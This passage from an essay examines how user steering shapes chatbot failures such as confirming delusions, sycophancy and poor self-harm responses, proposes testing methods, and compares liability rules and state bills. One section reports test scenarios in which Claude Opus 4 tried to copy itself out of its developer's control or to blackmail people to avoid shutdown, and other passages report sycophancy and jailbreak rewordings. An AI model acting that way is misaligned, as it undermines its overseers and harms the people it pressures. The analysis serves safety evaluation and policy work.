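The same method can measure the effect of a long history. When the researchers put another 350 messages of the original chat before the stretch, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such an effect could come from the chatbot's earlier replies influencing its later ones. But adding 100 messages raised delusional replies by about four percentage points even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

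A model that takes over midway might never have reached that point by itself, a drawback that Moore and colleagues acknowledge and that also affects EUDAIMONIA's longer conversations. The design therefore measures whether a model can correct course, but gives little evidence of how likely it is to go wrong initially. Moore and colleagues also note that their anonymised names sometimes included professional titles, which could let the model recognise that it was being tested.

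Anthropic has used the method on its own models. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, it compared results from three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm, all run without standing instructions. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single risky message | Conversation with several turns | Real conversation taken over midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
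| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models' scores differ by 1.5 points on single messages and by 55 points on the midway test. Users had shared the real conversations through a feedback button, and older Claude models had written the replies. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reported that the new model scored highest on the midway test, though within the margin of error of Opus 4.5. According to a footnote, the 70% score that Anthropic first published for Opus 4.5 came from an earlier version of that model. The suicide and self-harm results for Claude Fable 5.1 include no test of this kind.

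Sycophancy was harder to correct. When Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In conversations with a simulated user, all three had scored at least 70% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Judging by those conversations alone, the problem would have seemed nearly solved. The 10% may look worse than it is, because Anthropic did not select conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction.

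Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushing back. It had reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 because users can find it excessive. Each model received the same user messages, and Anthropic names a training decision as the likely cause, so the developer is responsible for the difference.

### A curve in place of a score

Each of these tests uses a different amount of steering, and a single score hides how much. A better report would give the failure rate at several levels. With $p(m,s)$ again standing for the chance that model $m$ fails when the user steers in manner $s$, the overall failure rate is

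$$F_m = \sum_s w_s\,p(m,s)$$

where $w_s$ is the share of real conversations at that level.

Suppose a tester runs two models, A and B, at four levels of steering. At level 1 the user talks neutrally, at level 2 he mentions a worry, at level 3 he sincerely keeps pressing it, as the man does, and at level 4 he attempts a jailbreak. The figures are invented, and these models are not the earlier A and B.

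| Level | Share of conversations | A fails | B fails | A's failures per million conversations | B's failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.1% | 3% | 970 | 29,100 |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5% | 6% | 450 | 540 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 60% | 20% | 600 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 0.22% | 3.1% | 2,220 | 30,640 |

In ordinary use, B fails about 14 times as often as A, but a tester who only attempted jailbreaks would call A three times as dangerous. About 95% of B's failures happen to people who did nothing to bring them on, so it makes no sense to say they steered the model. More than a quarter of A's failures happen to people who were trying to cause one. For the believer, at level 3, the choice of model hardly matters, and neither the jailbreak score nor the overall rate shows this.

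The ranking depends on who uses the model. If jailbreak attempts rose from 0.1% of conversations to about 7%, replacing neutral ones, A would become the worse model overall. The table also counts every failure equally, although a reply that helps an attacker build a weapon is far worse than one that flatters a lonely user. Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that its multi-turn grades do not distinguish mild from severe failures.

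Before drawing such a curve, the tester has to define the levels by the user's messages, without having seen the results. Calling a conversation heavily steered just because it ended badly would be circular reasoning. The share of conversations at each level may also differ between models, because a sycophantic model can turn a worried user into an insistent one. Some conversations that start at level 2 will then reach level 3 with one model but not with another. It would be safer to classify users by how they begin and let a simulated user react from there.

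### Failures too rare to see

The failure rate in neutral conversations is the most important number in the table and the hardest to measure. These conversations make up 97% of use, but A fails in only one in a thousand of them, so a tester who ran 100 would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

Angell and colleagues have a method that needs far fewer runs. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which makes harmful replies much more common. They then sample replies from the copy and correct for the fact that it writes them too often:

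$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{real}}(x_i \mid c)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $\hat{Q}(c)$ is the estimated chance of a harmful reply to message $c$, $k$ is the number of replies, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if reply $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if not. If the unsafe copy is a thousand times as likely as the real model to write a particular reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply. The estimates matched brute-force estimates but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate chances of around one in 10,000.

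They also had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's chance was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Each level on the steering curve needs to be tested with many wordings, because the result from a single message can be very unrepresentative.

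From enough such estimates, a tester can predict the worst case among messages nobody has tried. If $n$ users each send a message, the chance that at least one message has a risk above some threshold $\tau$ is

$$1 - P(Q \le \tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of messages fall below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated this chance from 30% of their reworded requests, and their predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%.

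The method isn't ready for the neighbour example. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders seldom have for the leading chatbots, and the experiments used single messages. The researchers explain how to extend it to whole conversations by adding a simulated user, and suggest sampling from a realistic range of ordinary messages. Such a study could in principle provide the rates and weights for the curve, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

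### Did the tester lead the model?

The question of who led whom also applies to some of the most alarming results in AI testing. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In some test scenarios, the model tried to copy itself out of the company's control or to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. It did this when it had no ethical way to protect itself and the tester had told it to "consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals".

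One can reasonably object that the tester closed off the harmless options and directed the model's attention to its own goals, so the blackmail was partly the tester's idea. But behaviour that a tester draws out still shows what a model can be led to do, and other people may later lead it to do the same, on purpose or by accident. The objection and the reply concern different levels of steering. The blackmail occurred under heavy steering, and presenting it as normal behaviour would be misleading. The card called these actions "rare and difficult to elicit".

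It also said they were more common than in earlier models. If the earlier models faced the same scenarios, the leading instructions cannot explain that increase, because every model received them. The increase would then reflect a change in disposition, though one measured under more steering than most users will apply.

The tester could settle much of any such dispute with two more runs, one without the leading sentence and one that gives the full instructions to other companies' models. If the behaviour stops without the sentence and most other models don't show it even with the full instructions, both the steering and the disposition were necessary. If nearly every model does the same thing, the result is a poor reason to single out one developer, but it may point to a weakness all the models share. How strange the instructions are also matters, since some could appear in innocent use.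 For example, a business could tell a model to think about its long-term goals.

### A blind test for chatbots

Researchers settled who was typing in facilitated communication by showing the helper and the client different pictures. A similar test might work for chatbots, but the design that follows is an inference from that research, not an established method.

The tester writes two vague suspicions about a neighbour: that he is watching the house and that he is stealing parcels. The first goes on a card for the person or model playing the user, and the second goes into background text that the chatbot receives but the user cannot see. The two then discuss the neighbour for thirty exchanges. Graders who don't know which side held which suspicion record what the last reply treats as fact.

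If the chatbot says the neighbour is watching the house, the idea came from the user. If it says he is stealing parcels, the idea came from the background text. If it makes some third accusation, neither card supplied it, and the transcript shows which side wrote it first. The tester should swap the cards in half of the runs, in case one suspicion is more likely to come up regardless of its source. The tester should also give both sides the same card in some runs, to show that the pair can reach a false conclusion at all, and give neither side a card in others.

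Whoever plays the user also shouldn't know which replies count as failures. Someone who knows might lead the chatbot towards those replies without noticing, just as the helpers guided their clients' hands. Huang and colleagues took this precaution in EUDAIMONIA by keeping their rules from the simulated user.

This test would trace where ideas came from, but it would not measure how readily the model accepts them. When the user suspects that the neighbour is watching and the chatbot agrees, the model has contributed its agreement to an idea that came from the user. To find out how much pressure it took to get the model to agree, the tester would have to repeat the test at several levels of steering and with several models.

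### What a test report should state

A reader who wants to know whether a failure came from the user's side or the model's needs more than a score. A useful report would state:

- the exact version of the model, the date, whether the tester used the app or the API, and any standing instructions
- who wrote the user's messages, with the full instructions if a model wrote them, or how the tester chose the transcripts if they came from real people
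- which model wrote the earlier replies, if the tested model took over midway
- how the same model responded to neutral messages, and how other models responded to the same user
- the failure rate at each level of steering, with the number of runs, the margin of error and the point in the conversation where failures began
- who graded the replies, how often the graders agreed, and how serious the failures were
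- what share of real conversations falls at each level

Outside researchers can supply most of this. The last item usually has to come from the developer, because only the developer can see how its users' conversations are spread across the levels.

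## Which liability rules fit which kind of steering?

A developer can see failures across millions of conversations, while each user sees only their own. This difference matters in Guido Calabresi's influential theory of accident law. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore generally fall on whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one.

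The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislators, applies this reasoning to AI. In its findings, it describes the developers of the most advanced models as "best positioned to prevent harm", because almost nobody else has access to the design choices, training data and test results. That is a good general argument, but a user can sometimes prevent the harm more easily.

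### A safeguard or the user's caution?

Suppose a risky conversation leads to an injury 1% of the time if neither side takes care, and the average injury costs $20,000. The expected harm is $200 per conversation. For $20 per risky conversation, the developer can add a monitor that detects growing suspicion and prompts the chatbot to change course. The user can also be cautious, for example by talking to a friend before acting on the chatbot's advice, which takes time and effort.

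The table adds the cost of any precautions to the expected harm that remains. The chance of injury is in brackets, and all the figures are fictional.

| User | Cost of user's caution | Neither takes care | Safeguard only | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, no warning | $90 | $200 (1%) | $60 (0.2%) | $150 (0.3%) | $130 (0.1%) |
| Believer, clear warning | $10 | $200 (1%) | $60 (0.2%) | $70 (0.3%) | $50 (0.1%) |
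| Deliberate attacker | $5 | $200 (1%) | $180 (0.8%) | $5 (0%) | $25 (0%) |
| User in crisis | Not able to | $600 (3%) | $140 (0.6%) | – | – |

The believer doesn't know which conversations call for caution, so he would have to check them all. Without a clear warning, relying on the safeguard alone is therefore the least burdensome option. If the chatbot clearly warns him that it may only be agreeing with him, he knows when to check, and the total burden is lowest when both sides take care. The attacker can stop attacking with almost no effort, while the safeguard often fails against him. The user in crisis cannot take precautions, so only the developer can prevent the harm.

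Liability will not deter an attacker who cannot be identified or has no money. If he is going to attack anyway, the cost is $200 without the safeguard and $180 with it, so the safeguard is still worth having. Because these users can send identical messages, one safeguard has to serve them all. In this example, who should bear the loss depends on the kind of user, but the safeguard is worth building whenever the user takes no care.

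That conclusion depends on the safeguard's price. The safeguard prevents $160 of harm per conversation with a believer and $480 with a user in crisis, but only $40 with an attacker, so at $50 it would not be worth building for attackers alone. The price also has to include the cost of false alarms, such as the annoyance of needless interruptions. If the monitor runs in 100 ordinary conversations for every risky one, a price of $20 per risky conversation allows about 20 cents for each ordinary one.

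### Three rules compared

Legislators could choose negligence, strict liability with a reduction for the user's fault, or immunity, under which the developer pays nothing. The next table shows the developer's expected cost per conversation with the unwarned believer, assuming courts make no mistakes, treat any harmful reply as a defect and find the believer not at fault.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Who bears the remaining $40 of harm |
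|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200 | $20 | The believer |
| Strict liability, reduced for user fault | $200 | $60 | The developer |
| Immunity | $0 | $20 | The believer |

Skipping a $20 safeguard that prevents $160 of harm is careless, so negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to build it.

The best argument for a negligence rule is that a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet businesses, made this case against a strict-liability bill in Illinois. It argued that outcomes depend heavily on what users type and how they interpret the reply, and that nobody can predict every failure before release. Under negligence, a company that tests carefully would not have to pay for failures it could not reasonably have prevented. The main drawback is that an injured person has to prove what a careful developer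 would have done, while the company holds most of the evidence. Negligence also gives developers little reason to look for safeguards beyond those a court would expect.

Strict liability does give the developer a reason to add new safeguards, because any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents saves the developer money. It also compensates the careful believer. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), another model bill, would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care. NetChoice objected that the Illinois bill, which has a similar rule, seemed to make companies pay even when users misuse a chatbot or ignore its warnings. This objection is weaker against the model bill, which keeps existing legal defences, so a court could presumably still reduce the award for a user's own fault.

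The developer can still have a reason to act after such a reduction. If jurors put half the fault on the user, the developer expects to pay $100 without the safeguard and $40 with it. Building the safeguard would save it money as long as the user's share stayed below 87.5%. But in a state that bars claims when the user's share exceeds 50%, a developer that expects juries to assign users 51% would pay nothing with or without the safeguard. The pure form of comparative fault therefore suits chatbots better than the forms with a cut-off.

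The best argument for immunity is that no safeguard is perfect. A developer that must pay for every remaining failure might withdraw a product that helps far more people than it hurts, and one large award could ruin a small company. Immunity also makes sense when an attacker sues over his own injury. But it leaves the user in crisis with the whole expected loss of $600, which he can do nothing to prevent, and it leaves a neighbour who never used the chatbot without a claim against the developer. Customers and regulators could still press for safeguards, but the developer would save $20 per risky conversation by not building this one.

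Strict liability with a pure reduction seems to fit the widest range of users. If each sued over his own injury, the attacker would lose most or all of the award, the believer would lose some of it if he ignored a clear warning, and the user in crisis would lose none. The weakness is that jurors have to tell these users apart, and Votruba's participants gave very different percentages for the same road accident. Negligence may be fairer when an attacker uses a new method to hurt somebody else, because even a careful developer might not have stopped him.

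### Refusals, surveillance and unread terms

Broad liability could make chatbots less useful. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) warned that a developer afraid of defamation suits might build a model that says only positive things about people, or nothing about them at all. Such a model might teach history poorly and withhold true information about a sexual predator. Liability gives developers a reason to prefer refusals, because people can sue over a harmful answer but rarely over an unhelpful refusal.

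The risk of losing customers discourages companies from making chatbots that refuse too much. Better safeguards also reduce the tradeoff between preventing harm and avoiding wrongful refusals. Guo and colleagues' monitor prevented more harm than a ready-made filter, with far fewer wrongful refusals. A court could treat needless refusals as one drawback of a proposed safeguard.

The other fear is that companies will watch their users more closely. To protect a fifteen-year-old or someone in crisis, a company must first identify them or else treat everyone as vulnerable. Under California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, companies must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). For chatbots that people open in a web browser, draft state rules would allow companies to estimate age from a user's face or check an identity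 document.

Restricting what companies do with users' data can limit the intrusion. New York's new law requires companies to delete age data after checking it, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Winters and colleagues would restrict "emotional profiling", which means using chats to infer a user's feelings or weaknesses, but they make an exception for user safety. A chatbot needs that exception because it can't respond to a crisis without detecting it. The exception carries a risk, since a company could use the same inference to keep a lonely person talking.

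A misuse defence would give developers a reason to forbid every risky use instead of building safeguards, if a sentence like "do not use this product for advice about self-harm" were enough to shift the loss to the user. Writing that sentence costs far less than a $20 safeguard. The believer might never read the terms, and if he did, he would not think a ban on misuse applied to him.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, addresses only part of this problem. It would void terms that waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it would hold developers liable for defects that cause harm through foreseeable use or misuse. But courts would infer a product's intended use from its market only if the developer had not specified one, so the wording of the terms could still affect liability.

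The same bill treats a deliberate attacker more sensibly. It counts people who use an AI system for themselves as "deployers", and a deployer who intentionally misuses the system can be liable to the person harmed. A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot to threaten his neighbour might fit this description, but the believer would not, because he doesn't intend any misuse.

### Replay as evidence of a safer design

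The AI LEAD Act would generally require an injured person who claims defective design to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the risk when the developer sold or distributed the product. Many American courts already apply a similar test. An expert could help meet it with a counterfactual replay, sending the man's thirty messages to a safer model available at the time and counting how often it urged a confrontation.

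In the invented figures used earlier, the careful model would have avoided 83% of the lax model's harmful replies, well above the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The typical model urged a confrontation in 40% of runs, compared with 60% for the lax model, so it would have avoided only a third of those replies. The man might therefore win or lose depending on which model the court accepts as a practical alternative. No court has settled on this calculation, and he would still have to show that the reply led to his injury.

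A competitor's model proves that a safer design was technically possible, but the developer can object that it was slower, more expensive or less capable. The comparison is stronger if the expert changes only one part of the developer's own product. That part could be the standing instructions, which greatly improved Claude Fable 5.1's responses about self-harm and cost much less than training a new model. The expert should also run harmless conversations through the alternative, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the replay without being a reasonable design.

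Since a replay can't show how the man would have answered different replies, the expert should start it at several points. A run that begins with his first message tests whether the other model would have encouraged him, while one that begins just before the thirtieth reply tests only whether it would have stopped encouraging him. A car's design is fixed at sale, but a company can change a chatbot every week, so the fairest comparison is with the version of the other model available on the day of the conversation.

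Replaying the conversation on other models from the same period would probably help the believer and the user in crisis more than the attacker. Models differ widely in how they handle ordinary messages and delusions, so a safer alternative often exists. If an attacker's new method works on every model of the period, there may be no safer alternative.

### What the developer's own tests show

The developer's pre-release tests help show what it could foresee. If it tested thirty-exchange conversations and saw the model confirm a user's suspicions, it can hardly claim the man's case was a surprise. If it tested only single questions, it may truthfully say it did not know. In failure-to-warn claims, however, the AI LEAD Act would also count what the developer should have foreseen from the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers have published many multi-turn failures, so a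 developer that did not look for them in 2026 would have a weak excuse.

If liability depended only on what a company actually knew, testing would increase its legal risk. Henderson and colleagues worried that developers might avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why". The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses this by having courts consider whether testing before release was thorough and independent. Developers would have to keep records of the results and of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If those records were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. The bill's list of tests includes jailbreaking but not long, sincere conversations, although a court could include them among a model's foreseeable uses.

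### Which records to keep, and for how long

A faithful replay needs more than the words on the screen. At a minimum, someone has to keep:

- the full transcript, with times and any files the user added
- the exact model version and a copy that still runs
- the standing instructions, the randomness settings and any memories from other chats
- the scores from safety monitors and any warnings the user saw

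The developer can keep most of the technical records without learning anything about a particular user. Transcripts, memories and safety scores are far more sensitive. They may describe an illness, a marriage or a crime, or people who never agreed to take part. The man's log, for instance, records his neighbour's movements. A company that stores such material for years creates a target for hackers, and investigators may want it too. Winters and colleagues would require the government to get a wiretap warrant before compelling a company to hand over chat logs.

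Current proposals set very different periods for keeping records. The Future of Life Institute would make developers keep their records, including logs of model behaviour, for at least six years after a model's release. Winters and colleagues would generally make companies delete chat logs after five years. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that a New Jersey bill would set the limit at two years.

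A short limit on how long companies store conversations protects privacy but can destroy the evidence for a claim. Under the AI LEAD Act, an injured person would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and that period would not start before they turned 18. Someone harmed at 15 could therefore sue until age 22. A strict two-year storage limit would require the company to delete the conversation by the time that person was 17, and a five-year limit by 20. Both deletion proposals would need a clear exception for possible claims. The model bill already allows longer storage where another law requires it.

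A better arrangement might be for developers to keep old models, instructions and test results for many years, but delete transcripts sooner unless the user reports harm or a monitor detects a serious incident. Winters and colleagues would also give users the right to download their own logs. Users could alter their copies, so the company could keep a digital fingerprint of each conversation, a short code that would reveal any change without storing the text. But downloads would not help a family that can't access a dead relative's account, or a neighbour who doesn't know the conversation took place.

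### The obstacles in 2023, and what has changed

Henderson and colleagues wrote before most of the current lawsuits and doubted that existing law could easily deal with harmful AI speech. One obstacle was Section 230, although they thought it would usually not protect a chatbot's developer, because the model writes new content rather than just passing on someone else's. They saw a stronger case for protection when a model closely imitates or reuses what the user supplied. On that view, steering could affect immunity as well as fault. A developer might argue that the chatbot only repeated the man's suspicions, but would have more trouble arguing that about the "pattern".

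Another obstacle was state of mind, because liability for helping someone commit a crime usually requires knowledge or intent, which is very hard to prove against a company whose model writes millions of replies. Causation was a third obstacle, particularly after a suicide, because the legal standards encourage defendants to portray the dead person as unstable. The researchers also noticed that a company's efforts to correct its model might weaken its immunity or show that it knew about a danger. They proposed a safe harbour from liability for companies that follow good practice in preventing false statements.

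Plaintiffs have since avoided the state-of-mind problem by suing for negligence and defective design, which don't require proof that anyone at the company intended or knew about a particular reply. Henderson and colleagues mentioned this possibility but concentrated on other kinds of liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let most of such a suit continue. The other obstacles remain. In *Raine*, OpenAI still relies on Section 230, and causation is still in dispute.

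California's AB 316 also removes one possible defence, that the AI acted autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill in October 2025. A company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity", including the user.

### Bills in Congress and the states

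The AI LEAD Act would go further, but it is not law. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action. The bill has no rule for reducing damages when the injured person was partly at fault. State rules might fill the gap, because the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it, but lawyers could still dispute whether those rules apply. When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill would make each liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", a rule that works only if courts can divide a jointly caused injury into portions.

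State legislators have proposed strict liability for chatbots. New Jersey's A5607 would impose it even on companies that took all reasonable care, and Giella reported in November 2026 that the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, but it requires companies to prevent injury to users, so if the man hit his neighbour, the neighbour might have to rely on ordinary product law. A similar Illinois bill, HB 5044, went back to the House Rules Committee in March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044*, although supporters and opponents still gave testimony in May.

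Legislators have had more success with safety requirements. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion chatbots passed by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, to detect suicidal statements, and to refer users who make them to help.

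Some of these laws directly address steering over many exchanges. Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, so showing a hotline number once isn't enough. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A chatbot can be capable of something it does only under pressure, so a company there would have to test with persistent users as well as neutral ones.

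California and New York have since added stricter rules for children. Eichen and Leong report that California's Adam's Law requires companies that let children use their chatbots to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot and to undergo independent audits. Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Eichen and Leong think it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans a dozen kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18. Levy (2026) explains in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue over violations.

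These laws protect the fifteen-year-old much better than the adult believer. Their crisis rules cover suicidal statements and, in some states, threats of violence, but a man who only says that his neighbour is watching him might trigger none of them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are also trying to narrow the laws with wording that exempts some of their main products.

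Congress could still override much of this. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If such a bill passed, the believer's position would depend on whether the federal duty covered one man's injury or only catastrophes, and whether he could sue to enforce it.
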